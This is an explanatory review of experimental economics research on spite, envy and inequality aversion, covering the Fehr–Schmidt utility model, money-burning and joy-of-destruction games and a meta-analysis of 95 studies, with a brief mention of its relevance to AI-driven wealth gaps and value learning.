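# Spite, inequality aversion and attitudes to AI futures

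## What spite, envy and inequality aversion are, and how to tell them apart

Spite, envy and inequality aversion are different reasons a person can have for wanting someone else to hold less money. Experimental economists study them by giving people small choices with real money. For example, one person has 10 and an anonymous stranger has 20, and the first person may pay 1 to destroy 5 of the stranger's money, which would leave them with 9 and 15. Someone who cares only about their own money, or who wishes the stranger well, will not pay. But when Zizzo and Oswald (2001) gave a similar choice to players of unequal wealth in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, most paid to destroy some of the other players' money.

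Spite is wanting another person to be worse off for its own sake, even if that leaves oneself worse off too. It does not depend on who is richer. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) gives a strict version, in which a spiteful person always values the other's money negatively, whatever the distribution and however well the other has behaved. Envy is narrower. It is a dislike of another person having more, and it stops when the gap closes. Inequality aversion is a dislike of gaps between one's own outcome and other people's. It is called disadvantageous when the person is behind and advantageous when the person is ahead, so envy is the disadvantageous half on its own.

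The literature uses these terms more loosely. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, separate spite from punishment by motive. A punisher does harm to change the target's future behaviour, while a spiteful person's goal is the harm itself. They cite two animal experiments to illustrate the difference. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchin monkeys did so if the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues count the capuchins as spiteful, but on the definitions above they look envious, because they were reacting to the partner having more.

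Deservingness is the judgement that someone's gain matches the effort or merit behind it, and it is separate from the size of a gap. Two strangers can each be 10 ahead, one through work and the other because an experimenter handed out gifts by alphabetical order of surname, which is how Zizzo and Oswald picked their favoured players. Many people would treat these two strangers differently, which a pure dislike of gaps can't explain.

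These distinctions have some practical importance because advanced AI may make nearly everyone richer while putting the people who own or control it much further ahead than any rich group is now. A plan to share the gains could satisfy people who dislike gaps, but it would do nothing for people who want others to lose. The distinctions also matter for value learning, in which an AI system works out what people want from their choices, feedback or statements and acts on what it infers. A person who pays 1 to remove 5 from a stranger could equally want a smaller gap or a poorer stranger.

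### A formula for disliking gaps

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula simple enough to work by hand. Write x for a person's own payoff and y for the other person's. The person's utility is then

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0)

The first "max" term is the amount by which the person is behind, and it is zero for anyone who is not behind. The second is the amount by which the person is ahead. The weight a therefore measures envy, and b measures discomfort at being ahead. (The original uses the Greek letters α and β.)

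Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a, and that it lies between 0 and 1. They base the first assumption on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, in which subjects ranked outcomes for themselves and a comparison person and minded being behind much more than being ahead. At b = 0.5, a richer person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one. They keep b below 1 because at b = 1 the richer person would throw away a dollar just to shrink the lead, which they find very implausible. They set no upper limit on a.

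The formula also uses equal payoffs as the fair benchmark. This is reasonable in a laboratory, where people are strangers and get their roles by lot, but much less clearly so outside, where people choose whom to compare themselves with. Fehr and Schmidt treat the choice of comparison group as an empirical question and mention interview evidence that workers in non-union firms compare themselves only with their colleagues and the firm itself.

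### When paying to destroy is worthwhile

Suppose the person is behind and may pay c to destroy d of the richer person's money. Paying lowers the person's own payoff by c. It also narrows the gap, but only by d − c, because the payer has become poorer too. As long as the payer does not end up ahead, utility changes by

−c + a × (d − c)

and this is positive when a is greater than c/(d − c). At a price of 1 to 5 the threshold is 1/4. The opening example gives the same answer: utility is 10 − 10a before paying and 9 − 6a after, so paying wins when a exceeds 0.25. At a price of 1 to 2 the threshold rises to 1. If destruction costs the payer as much as it costs the target, no amount of envy makes it worthwhile, since the gap stays where it was.

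The same reasoning covers the ultimatum game, the experiment from which most of the numbers for a derive. A proposer offers a responder a share s of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − s; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. For an offer below one half, accepting gives the responder a utility of s − a(1 − 2s), and refusing gives zero. The lowest acceptable share is therefore

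s = a/(1 + 2a)

With a = 0.75, the threshold for refusing an offer is 0.75/2.5, or 30 percent of the money. With a = 1/3, it is 20 percent. A responder who turns down an offer of s pays s to destroy 1 − s, and putting those amounts into the burning rule gives the same condition. Someone who is only just willing to pay 1 to destroy 5 should therefore refuse any offer below one sixth of the money.

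In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed in 2006, responders refused 40 to 60 percent of offers below 20 percent of the sum. To match results of this kind, the 1999 paper assumed that a is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for another 30 percent, 1 for another 30 percent and 4 for the last 10 percent. If that distribution held everywhere, seven people in ten would pay 1 to remove 5 from a sufficiently richer stranger.

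There are good reasons to doubt that it holds everywhere. A responder who refuses 15 percent may dislike the gap, or may be angry at the person who proposed it. Charness and Rabin (2000), in *Social Preferences*, describe a 1995 experiment by Blount that varied where the offer came from. With 10 dollars to divide, the average minimum that responders would accept was 2.91 dollars when the proposer stood to gain from the split, but 1.20 dollars when a random device had produced it. In the formula, those minimums correspond to values of a of roughly 0.70 and 0.16. The first is well above the threshold for burning at 1 to 5, and the second is below it. So a good part of what looks like envy in the ultimatum game seems to be a reaction to being treated badly. Fehr and Schmidt accept that their weights can capture such reactions, and they say that the formula does not explain why a and b are positive.

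Another experiment in the same paper, by Charness and Grosskopf, gives stronger evidence for the same conclusion. Subjects could take 625 pesetas and leave another person with 1,200, or take 600 and leave the other with 600. Choosing equality meant paying 25 to destroy 600, and an a of about 0.04 is enough to make someone do that. Only 12 percent chose equality, where the assumed spread of a would predict 70. Nobody in that experiment had provoked anyone. Zizzo and Oswald's players, who watched others receive unearned gifts and could expect to lose money to fellow players, were much more willing to pay to destroy others' money. Charness and Rabin warn that their experiments may understate people's dislike of gaps.

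### One choice, several motives

Even a perfectly measured a would leave a difficulty. For a person who is behind, the Fehr–Schmidt formula is x − a(y − x), which rearranges to

(1 + a)x − ay

The rearranged formula puts a positive weight on the person's own payoff and a negative weight on the other's, as a spiteful person's utility does. In Levine's 1998 model, leaving aside its terms for reciprocity, a spiteful person maximises x − sy, where s now stands for the strength of the spite, between 0 and 1, rather than a share of the pie. Dividing the rearranged formula by 1 + a gives the same expression, with s equal to a/(1 + a), and changes none of the person's choices. An envy weight of 0.25 becomes a spite weight of 0.2, which is also the point at which a spiteful person starts paying 1 to remove 5. Varying the price does not distinguish the two motives, because every value of a has a matching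 value of s, so they produce the same behaviour among people who are behind and stay behind.

The three motives have different effects once the person is level or ahead. The table shows this for three people whose weights match when they are behind. The inequality-averse person has a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the envious one has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and the spiteful one has s = 1/3. Each entry is the change in utility from paying, so the person pays when it is positive.

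| Motive | Behind by 10: pay 1 to remove 5 | Level: pay 1 to remove 5 | Ahead by 10: pay 1 to give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | +1.00 | −2.00 | +0.50 |
| Envy only | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Spite | +0.67 | +0.67 | −2.67 |

Charness and Grosskopf ran choices of this kind in which the chooser always received 600 pesetas and decided only what the other person got. About 33 percent gave the other person 600 rather than 900, which could be envy, inequality aversion or spite. About 11 percent gave the other person 400 rather than 600. Neither envy nor inequality aversion can explain that choice, because the two would have been equal at 600. Charness and Rabin conclude that roughly a third of the people who pull others down to their own level would also push them below it. This estimate assumes that the 11 percent are a subset of the 33 percent, and fewer people may be willing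 to harm others when they have to give up money to do it. Still, it suggests that most people who pull others down to their own level do so to close the gap, while a sizeable minority have another motive.

It is still unclear what that minority wants. Some people enjoy being ahead, which means a negative b in the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but left them out because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games in the 1999 paper. Charness and Rabin's two-player formula for a taste for outdoing others reduces to a person's own payoff minus a fraction of the other's, which is also the formula for spite. So choices over final payoffs cannot show whether a person wants the other to lose or wants to be ahead.

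Researchers have tried to separate these motives further by changing the game. In a money-burning game, such as Zizzo and Oswald's, players can pay to destroy others' earnings after the experimenters have created inequality, so they may act from envy, resentment of undeserved gains or spite. In a joy-of-destruction game, players start with equal expected endowments and have no wrongdoing to punish and nothing to gain. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews joy-of-destruction games and proposes a longer utility function, which keeps the dislike of gaps in one term and adds others for the satisfaction of the act of destroying, the amount of damage done, and retaliating against unkindness. Retaliation is hard to rule out when both players can destroy, because a person may destroy only because they expect the other to do so (pre-emptive retaliation). The cleanest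 tests therefore let one player destroy while the other can do nothing.

### Comparing oneself with the average

The main rival to the Fehr–Schmidt formula, usually called the Bolton–Ockenfels model, appeared a year later in *ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000). It proposes that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, meaning their share of the total. For any given payoff of their own, people most prefer a share of one over the number of players. With two players, the models mostly agree. In the opening example, paying 1 to remove 5 raises the payer's share from 33 to 37.5 percent, closer to half.

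With three or more people, the Bolton–Ockenfels and Fehr–Schmidt models make different predictions about whom an envious person will target. Suppose someone has 10, their neighbour has 4 and a tycoon they know of has 100. The average is 38, so this person has less than average, and in the Bolton–Ockenfels model destroying 1 of the neighbour's money raises their share of the total exactly as much as destroying 1 of the tycoon's. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, people compare themselves with each other person separately, so only destroying the tycoon's money is worthwhile. Destroying the neighbour's would widen this person's lead over the neighbour.

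The evidence leans towards people comparing themselves with others one at a time. Zizzo and Oswald found that most players burned the richest other player's money at least as heavily as the next richest's, a pattern the Bolton–Ockenfels model does not predict. In another experiment, described in Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 chapter, one player divided money with a second who had none, while a third held exactly a fair share of the total and could pay to punish the divider. The Bolton–Ockenfels model gives the third player no reason to punish, but about 60 percent of third players did. In some three-person bargaining experiments, responders accepted or refused offers according to their own share and ignored how little a bystander got, which does fit the model. Charness and Rabin suspect that those refusals were retaliation against the proposer, in which case they are weak evidence of how people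 compare incomes.

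## Laboratory games in which people pay to destroy others' money

Refusals in the ultimatum game are a poor measure of envy, because many responders seem to be punishing the proposer, as Blount's experiment suggested. Zizzo and Oswald review experiments by Hoffman and co-authors that also suggest this. Proposers who had earned the role by scoring well on a general knowledge quiz offered significantly less than those chosen at random. In bargaining experiments of this kind, responders also accepted more unequal splits from proposers who had earned their position. Responders who minded only the size of the gap would have had no reason to be more lenient.

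Refusal rates are also hard to interpret. Proposers usually offer at least what they think responders will accept, so a low refusal rate may only mean that proposers were cautious. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) leaves ultimatum games out of its meta-analysis partly for this reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking responders in advance which offers they would refuse, but an earlier meta-analysis of ultimatum games found more refusals with that method. A cleaner test of envy needs a game without offers.

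### Burning after undeserved gifts

Zizzo and Oswald ran such a game at Warwick University in July 1998, with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, two players in each group received 100 units of an experimental currency, worth 0.6 pence each, and the other two received 130. Players could bet any part of this at fair odds (one chance in three of winning twice the stake, two in three of losing it). The favoured two then received a gift of 500 more units. Everyone saw these advantages on their screens. By the end of the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6.

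The players then had one chance to destroy one another's money. They decided simultaneously and anonymously, and nobody could profit from it. The price varied by session, from 0.02 to 0.25 units for each unit destroyed, so destroying a favoured player's typical 1,800 units (£10.80) cost from about 22 pence to £2.70.

Of the players, 62.5 percent paid to destroy someone's money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings this way. Zizzo and Oswald had expected burning to stop at the top price, 0.25. Players did burn less at that price, about 525 units on average compared with about 940 at the lower prices, but they still gave up 14.6 percent of their own earnings to do it. The share of players who burned anything showed no clear relation to the price. Envy models predict that some people will stop burning as the price rises, and Zizzo and Oswald call the absence of this effect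 an anomaly. It is a little less surprising given that three of the four prices were close to zero.

Some players may have misunderstood the screen. Zizzo and Oswald checked this with a questionnaire, and when they dropped the ten people whose answers showed confusion, the share of burners hardly changed. The sessions in which they gave an extra spoken explanation, about half of the total, had a lower share of burners (58 percent against 67) but more money destroyed. So confusion probably accounts for only a few of the burners. Another weakness of the design was that balances could not fall below zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn others' money for free. However, players who went bankrupt were no more common among the burners than among the rest.

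Players may have removed money because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, and this objection is harder to dismiss. The instructions used the neutral word "eliminate", but they also urged players to practise on the screen, in some sessions for at least ten minutes, and players could use the screen only to remove money. They could reasonably have concluded that removing money was the point of the exercise.

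Another concern is that the sums are small. Zizzo and Oswald reply that ultimatum experiments with much larger sums, including one in Indonesia, produced the same general pattern. This evidence is indirect, since refusing an offer is different from burning a stranger's winnings. A 2023 study by Masclet and Rebière compared small real sums with imaginary ones. According to Jeon and Mago, people in that study destroyed slightly less when the money was real, and responded to the price and the starting distribution in much the same way. Going from no stakes to small stakes therefore changes little, which is some reassurance about studies that use hypothetical choices, but nobody has shown in a burning game that going from £10 to a month's wages would change equally little.

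Richer players lost more than they would have if people had burned money blindly. Blind burning would also hit richer players harder, because they have more to lose, but when Zizzo and Oswald simulated it, the rank correlation between a victim's wealth and the damage was only about 0.16, compared with 0.58 in the experiment. Players who had received no gift also responded to the source of a victim's money. They destroyed about one more unit for each extra unit the victim had received as a gift, and targeted betting winnings much less. Nearly nine in ten of the burners in this group burned the players with gifts at least as heavily as the other player without one.

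Favoured players, by contrast, burned betting winnings about twice as heavily as gifts, and around 15 percent of the burners among them burned the poorer players' money at least as heavily as the other favoured player's. Zizzo and Oswald think that many favoured players expected to be attacked and retaliated in advance. One wrote on the questionnaire of having known what the others would do: "So I fried them first". The design makes it impossible to tell how much of the burning was due to envy, resentment of the gifts or pre-emptive retaliation, because nearly all the rich players were undeservedly rich and every player could burn every other player's money.

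### When nobody has to fear being burned

Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, removed the last of these motives, the wish to pre-empt an attack. The betting, gifts and prices stayed the same, but after all four players had decided, the computer picked one at random and carried out only that player's choices. Anyone whose choices took effect was therefore safe from the other players. Of the 71 Oxford participants whose choices Zizzo could use, 47.9 percent burned others' money, compared with 62.5 percent in the original game.

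A drop of about 15 points is roughly what we would expect if some of the original burners had acted out of fear, but the comparison is shaky because the two experiments used a different mix of prices and slightly different instructions. When Zizzo compared only the sessions with a price of 0.25, he found no significant difference in the share of burners or the amount they burned. The comparison of amounts covered only about 26 burners, so it could easily have missed a real fall. Jeon and Mago, who review this experiment together with later one-sided games, interpret it as showing that people burn less, and take more account of the price, once the threat is gone.

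Nearly half of the players still burned others' money when they had nothing to fear. Favoured and unfavoured players did so about equally often (47 and 49 percent), but this doesn't rule out envy, since one favoured player could still have less than the other. In the version Zizzo later published in *Money burning and rank egalitarianism with random dictators* (2003), 75 percent of burners took at least as much from the richest of the others as from the next richest, and at least as much from the next richest as from the poorest. Most of this burning therefore looks like an attempt to reduce the richest players' lead. We can't tell from it whether the burners objected to the gap itself or to how it had arisen.

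Another experiment in Zizzo's working paper bears on the complaint that these games offer players nothing to do except destroy. Each of the 127 players could pay a flat fee of 10 percent of their own money to burn or move the other players' money as they liked. In about half of the sessions, they could also steal it by moving it to themselves. Where stealing was impossible, two thirds paid the fee, and players burned about 20 percent of the others' money. Where stealing was possible, everyone paid, and burning fell to about 8 percent.

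So players burn a good deal less money when they have something more useful to do, but they do not stop altogether. About a third of the players who could steal also burned money, although stealing the same money would have made them richer and left the victim no better off. They also left between £5 and £12.50 per person unstolen, so they were not simply taking all they could.

A referee suggested to Zizzo that players might have paid the fee to relieve boredom, or for the pleasure of "playing God". Zizzo answered that players could experiment with the numbers on the practice screen for as long as they liked at no cost, and that many did so and then chose to burn nothing. This is a fair reply if players just wanted something to do during the session, but it does little to rule out that they wanted their decision to have a real effect. Müller and co-authors tested boredom more directly in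 2022 and, according to Jeon and Mago, found that destruction fell significantly when participants had another activity alongside the game. Boredom probably inflates destruction rates in the simplest games, where participants make only a single decision about whether to destroy.

### Incomes assigned by a computer

The gifts in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment were deliberately arbitrary, and they may have provoked people. In the game that Dawes, Fowler and colleagues devised for *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007), a computer gave each player a random sum, so nobody had any special reason to feel slighted. Four anonymous players saw what the others in their group had received, and each could then spend money to change the others' incomes (Johnson, Dawes and colleagues, 2009). In a later version, a player could buy up to ten "negative" tokens and ten "positive" tokens for each of the others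 (Dawes, 2012).

People paid both to lower and to raise others' incomes, even though there was no cooperation to reward and no cheating to punish. They did so more often, and in larger amounts, when incomes were more unequal. Their feelings towards the top earners also became more negative as inequality grew, and those who expressed such feelings spent more both on cutting above-average incomes and on raising below-average ones. Their extra spending on raising incomes is the most informative result, because inequality aversion, unlike spite or envy, gives people a reason to pay for a stranger's gain.

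The game has its own limits. All four players could act, so some may have cut a rich player's income because they expected that player to cut theirs. Players offered both kinds of token may also feel invited to even out incomes. But Johnson and colleagues found that people with stronger preferences for equality in this game were also more willing to punish free-riders in a separate game about contributing to a common pot. Some of what experimenters record as punishment for bad behaviour therefore seems likely to come from the same dislike of inequality.

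### Destruction when nobody is ahead

Abbink and Sadrieh removed inequality in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). In their joy-of-destruction game, as Jeon and Mago describe it, two anonymous players with equal expected endowments could each destroy the other's money over several rounds, at no cost to themselves. In the "open" version, the victim always learned what the other player had done. In the "hidden" version, a random draw might also destroy the victim's money, so the victim could not be sure the other player was responsible.

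Players destroyed money 8.5 percent of the time in the open version, and less as the rounds went on. In the hidden version the rate was nearly 40 percent and stayed there. Players who happened to start with less money did not destroy more than others, which counts against envy as the motive. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that some people enjoy being nasty and hold back mainly when the victim will know.

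With several rounds, though, fear of revenge in the next round could alone have kept the rate down in the open version. Abbink and Herrmann therefore ran a one-round version in 2011 and made players pay one unit for every five they destroyed. The rates were 10 percent in the open version and 25.8 percent in the hidden one. Neither free destruction nor fear of later revenge could explain this gap, so the result looked reliable.

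Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, repeated Abbink and Herrmann's comparison of open and hidden burning with 300 Czech and Slovak students and found no significant difference. Their experiment had a 93 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. Only 8.6 percent of the students burned money in the standard game, although burning was free. The rate may have been low partly because the students had first taken part in an unrelated experiment, which the researchers included so that the burning decision would not stand out as the focus of the study. But such low rates are common in laboratories, so this precaution may not have made much difference.

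Staněk and colleagues then tried to find out why people burn. They asked each student to decide twice more, once for a partner who had burned and once for a partner who had not. In a further task, the student had 30 crowns, an inactive partner had 60, and the student could burn 30 of the partner's crowns to make them equal. A spiteful person should burn every time. An inequality-averse person should burn when the partner has burned and also when the inactive partner has more. Someone who only retaliates should burn when the partner has burned but leave the inactive partner's money alone.

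On this test, 45 percent of the students were reciprocal, 45 percent never burned money, 6 percent were inequality-averse, 1.7 percent (five people) were spiteful, and the rest were inconsistent. Of the 26 students who had burned money in the standard game, 15 were reciprocal and five were spiteful.

The reciprocal share may be too high, because people seem to destroy more when asked in advance what they would do in each case than when they act in the case that arises. The low figures for spite and inequality aversion are harder to dismiss, since burning was free and even a faint wish to do harm should have led subjects to burn. Fewer than one in ten of these students reduced a richer partner's money to match their own, compared with about a third of subjects who faced a similar costless choice in Charness and Grosskopf's experiment. Such a large difference between two simple experiments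 with students is a reason not to treat any one percentage as a fact about people in general.

The best laboratory estimates of pure spite come from one-sided versions of the joy-of-destruction game. In the four experiments that Jeon and Mago list, the destruction rates were zero, 4 percent, about 11 percent and 15.5 percent.

Experimenter demand might still account for some of these last few percent, but a 2019 study by Vorlaufer of 480 participants in rural Namibia gives some evidence against this. When people had to tell the experimenter their decision in person, 15.8 percent destroyed money. When the experimenter could identify them but the other participants could not, 29.8 percent did. If people had destroyed money to please the experimenter, reporting in person should have raised the rate. A simple explanation based on shame doesn't fit either, because the rate was only 19.4 percent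 when not even the experimenter could identify them.

### What ninety-five studies have in common

Karakostas and colleagues collected 95 studies from 38 countries, with 24,086 participants and 359 treatments. They included studies in which participants could reduce other people's real-money earnings, were not deceived, and had no financial reason to do so. Across all treatments, participants used about 30 percent of their opportunities to destroy money and destroyed about 20 percent of the maximum possible. The second figure includes participants who destroyed nothing, so those who did destroy money destroyed considerably more than 20 percent of what they could have.

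Around these averages, the share of opportunities that people used ranged from zero to 88 percent in individual treatments. It also varied greatly by kind of game, as the averages that Karakostas and colleagues give for each kind show.

| Kind of game | Opportunities used to destroy | Share of the maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendetta games | 60% | 51% |
| Contests | 48% | 15% |
| Coordination games | 39% | 39% |
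| Joy-of-destruction games | 34% | 29% |
| Allocation games | 25% | 21% |
| Money-burning games | 23% | 16% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | 14% | 6% |

In a vendetta game, two players take turns stealing from each other at a loss. In contests, people sabotage rivals, and in most of the coordination games either player can disable the other. People in allocation games choose between ready-made splits. In social dilemmas with counter-punishment, people first contribute to a common pot, then play rounds in which they can punish one another and retaliate.

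Destruction is more common in joy-of-destruction games than in money-burning games, even though money-burning games add inequality as a motive. The two groups of studies also differ in the price and visibility of destruction and in where they took place, so the comparison does not show that inequality makes people kinder.

Karakostas and colleagues tried to separate such influences statistically. Across 51 studies of joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, people destroyed less often when destruction cost them something, although the price did not clearly change the amount they destroyed. They destroyed about nine percentage points less often when the way of earning money was fair. Single-round games had more destruction than repeated ones. People also seemed to hold back when other participants could see what they did, but not when only the victim could. The victim-only result fits Staněk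 and colleagues, who did not find a difference between open and hidden destruction, better than it fits the original result. Pressure from an authority raised the amount destroyed, so participants do respond to what they think an experimenter wants, at least when the experimenter makes it plain.

Karakostas and colleagues found that both the frequency and the amount of destruction were about 15 points higher in field experiments than in laboratory ones, and that online experiments also had more destruction than laboratory ones. They take this as support for the laboratory findings. That is reasonable, because we would expect less destruction outside laboratories if the laboratory setting produced it. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the field studies often recruited farmers, herders or refugees, so the people changed along with the setting, and the task was usually still a researcher's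 game. Publication bias does not seem to have inflated the figures, since published studies reported somewhat less destruction than unpublished ones.

*Antisocial behavior in experiments* (Sanjaya, 2023), an earlier review of 46 studies, named the reduction of inequality and pure spite as the main motives. Karakostas and colleagues expected people who were behind through bad luck to destroy more than others, but found that they did not, either in the full set of studies or in the joy-of-destruction and money-burning games. They suggest that differences between the studies may have hidden the effect, or that people who were behind may have expected the lucky ones not to destroy their money and held back in return. They also suggest that inequality aversion may work differently when people destroy money than when they share it.

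### Burning when ahead

Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011), in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, had already found something similar in an experiment that varied only who was ahead and by how much. They paired 318 people at the University of Rennes. One person in each pair could pay 10 points to remove 50 from the other, who could do nothing about it. Eight points were worth one euro. In one set of tasks, the decider had 50 points and the other person had between 50 and 600. In another, the other person had 50 and the decider had between 70 and 600.

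Deciders burned more when they were ahead than when they were behind. Of those who faced both sets of tasks, 26 burned more often when ahead and 12 more often when behind. At least a third of deciders burned when they were far ahead. The rate was also high when both players had 50 points, and significantly higher than in any task in which the decider was behind.

Inequality aversion cannot explain why deciders burn a partner's money when they are ahead or level. A decider with 300 points who burns a partner's 50 ends up with 290 against zero, which costs the decider money and widens the gap. If both start with 50, burning leaves 40 against zero and creates a gap. Envy cannot explain these choices either, because nobody in these tasks had more than the decider. Even when the decider was behind, at most about a quarter of choices were to burn, far fewer than the seven in ten that Fehr and Schmidt's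 assumed weights imply at this price.

Simple spite does not fit the results well, either. A spiteful person would burn equally often in all the tasks, because the price never changes. Richer deciders may have burned more partly because they could better afford it, since 10 points is a fifth of 50 but less than a fiftieth of 600. But this does not explain the high rate when both players had 50, because a decider with 50 points paid the same fifth there as when behind. Abbink and colleagues prefer to call the motive aggressive competitiveness, a wish to win or to extend a lead.

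They then offered other participants the same outcomes, described differently. Both people now started with what they would have had after the harm in the first version, and the decider could gain 10 points by giving the other person 50, instead of paying 10 to destroy 50. Harming the other person now meant refusing this offer and forgoing the 10 points. Overall, people chose the harmful outcome about as often as before (24.0 percent of the time, against 25.2), but deciders now did more harm when they were behind, reversing the earlier pattern, much as inequality aversion would predict.

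The similar totals are good evidence against one version of the demand objection. If people destroyed money only because they felt they ought to do something, they should have done much less harm when the harmful option was to leave things as they were. But the reversal is a problem for measuring a person's envy or spite once and applying the number elsewhere. Both versions offered the same pairs of outcomes, yet deciders looked envious or competitive depending on whether the question was about destroying money or creating it.

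Abbink and colleagues also asked the passive players to predict what the deciders would do. Under both wordings, these players expected deciders who were behind to destroy more, out of envy. The researchers had guessed the same about the destruction version before they ran it.

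## What raises and lowers destruction: unfairness, scarcity, fear and groups

The passive players in Abbink and colleagues' experiment could not act on what they expected the deciders to do. Such expectations matter much more when both players can strike.

### Fear of attack

In a first-strike game that Abbink and de Haan ran in 2014, two players are paired for several rounds and earn money from small tasks. In any round, a player can pay to "deactivate" the other, which destroys the other's earnings, lowers what they can earn later and prevents them from retaliating. Jeon and Mago report that nobody used this option when only one player had it, but that the destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both did. Most strikes came in the first round, and pairs who did not strike in that round destroyed much less afterwards.

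Simunovic and co-authors found much the same in 2013 with a single round. About half of the participants struck when both players could, and 4 percent when only one could. When the researchers added the option to defend against a strike, most of those who had chosen to strike defended instead. These people apparently wanted to be safe and had little interest in harming the other player.

Even a purely selfish person can have a good reason to strike in such games. If striking costs c, and a strike by the other player would cost L, then striking first is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is greater than c/L. If c is one fifth of L, for example, the chance only has to be above 20 percent. Two players who aren't spiteful can therefore end up striking because each suspects the other of spite.

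In the ordinary joy-of-destruction game, unlike the first-strike games, both players decide at the same time and destroying the partner's money does not protect one's own. Pre-emptive retaliation here is more like revenge for something that has not happened yet, but it still seems to be common. In Abbink and Herrmann's one-round version, 56.3 percent of those who destroyed money in the hidden treatment expected their partner to do the same, as did 85.7 percent in the open one. These percentages probably overstate the role of fear, because some players may have already decided to destroy money and then assumed that others would too, or said so as an excuse. The first-strike games are better evidence because the experimenters decided who was in danger.

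### Scarcity

Prediger and co-authors (2014) ran a joy-of-destruction game with herders in southern Namibia, in areas with similar politics and culture but different pasture yields. According to Jeon and Mago, 40 percent of herders in low-yield areas paid to reduce an anonymous partner's income, compared with 23.3 percent in high-yield areas. Among herders who expected their partner to reduce their income, 93 percent in low-yield areas and 69 percent in high-yield areas reduced their partner's. Among those who did not expect it, the rates were 22 and 7 percent.

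These figures imply that herders in low-yield areas were no more likely to expect an attack than those in high-yield areas. If q is the share of herders in low-yield areas who expected an attack, then 0.93q + 0.22(1 − q) = 0.40, so q is about 0.25. The same calculation for the high-yield areas gives about 0.26. Herders in low-yield areas were more destructive whether or not they expected an attack, and about two thirds of the difference in destruction between the areas came from people who did not expect one.

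Prediger and co-authors think that long competition over scarce resources makes people more hostile. This fits the figures, but nobody assigned the herders to their areas at random, and the people who stay on poor land may differ from those who leave. Saleh found a similar pattern in 2020 among Syrian refugees, who destroyed more in camp districts with fewer facilities. That study is open to the same objection, but it makes it less likely that the Namibian result was peculiar to the sites studied. In Namibia, 16 percent of the people who destroyed also gave more than the median to a common pot in another game, so not all of them were simply unkind.

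### Unfair pay

Grosch and Rau (2020), in *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior*, varied the fairness of a pay rule while keeping the pay gaps the same. In their experiment, 252 students at the University of Göttingen counted zeros in grids for eight minutes. In every session, half of the students got nothing, a quarter got €5 and a quarter got €15. Under the competitive rule, the half who performed better got the money. Under the random rule, a computer drew the winners. Under the discriminatory rule, the computer first excluded half of the students at random, and the others then competed for the €5 and €15 payments.

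The researchers then paired each unpaid student with a paid one and gave both six canteen vouchers worth €1 each. Each student could destroy the other's vouchers for free. Half the time a random draw replaced the student's decision, so nobody could be sure whether a student or the draw had caused a loss.

| Pay rule | Unpaid students who destroyed vouchers | Their rating of the pay (1 = very unfair, 10 = very fair) | Correlation between envy and destruction |
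|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 50% | 3.45 | 0.16 |
| Competitive | 31% | 4.96 | 0.28 |
| Random | 29% | 3.74 | 0.39 |

The last column uses each student's envy weight (a in the Fehr–Schmidt formula), which Grosch and Rau measured at the start of the session. Under the competitive and random rules, more envious students destroyed more vouchers. Under the discriminatory rule, destruction was high among both less and more envious students. Grosch and Rau conclude that exclusion provokes people whatever their aversion to inequality, and that they then harm co-workers who had no part in the decision.

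The finding about envy is weak because there were only about 40 unpaid students under each rule, and with so few people correlations of 0.16 and 0.28 could easily differ by chance. The unpaid students also thought random pay was about as unfair as discriminatory pay, but fewer of them destroyed anything under the random rule, so a sense of unfairness can't be the whole explanation. Grosch and Rau suggest that frustration is the other part, since students under the discriminatory rule had worked in the hope of a bonus, while those under the random rule knew from the start that effort would not help. The excluded students did not destroy significantly more than students who had lost the fair competition and faced a €15 winner, so a large enough gap seems to provoke people about as much as an unfair rule does.

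In *Moving on up* (Gangadharan, Grossman and Vecci, 2018; published 2021), low- and high-income players took part in an investment game and could pay to reduce one another's payoffs. Some low-income players could move into the high-income group through luck or effort. Jeon and Mago report that in this study the prospect of moving up significantly reduced destruction, mainly among low-income players, and that mobility through effort reduced it more than mobility through luck. Fairness is one explanation. Another is hope, since people who expect to be rich soon have less reason to mind being behind now, and they may be too optimistic about what their own effort will achieve.

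### Do people object to inequality or to unfairness?

Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom argued in 2017 that people who seem to dislike inequality actually dislike unfairness. In their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Fairness > equality* (2017), they write that "there is no evidence that people are bothered by economic inequality itself". They say that when fairness and equality conflict, people prefer fair inequality to unfair equality.

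Much of the evidence so far is compatible with this. Zizzo and Oswald's players burned arbitrary gifts, and Karakostas and colleagues found less destruction where people had earned their money fairly. Research on children partly supports it. Engelmann and Tomasello (2019) argue that children accept unequal shares if the procedure gave everyone an equal chance. But in the Social Development and Learning Lab's *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions when Judging the Fairness of Inequality*, a researcher flipped a coin to decide which of two children would get more stickers. By age seven or eight, half of the children called the unequal result bad even when the coin was fair.

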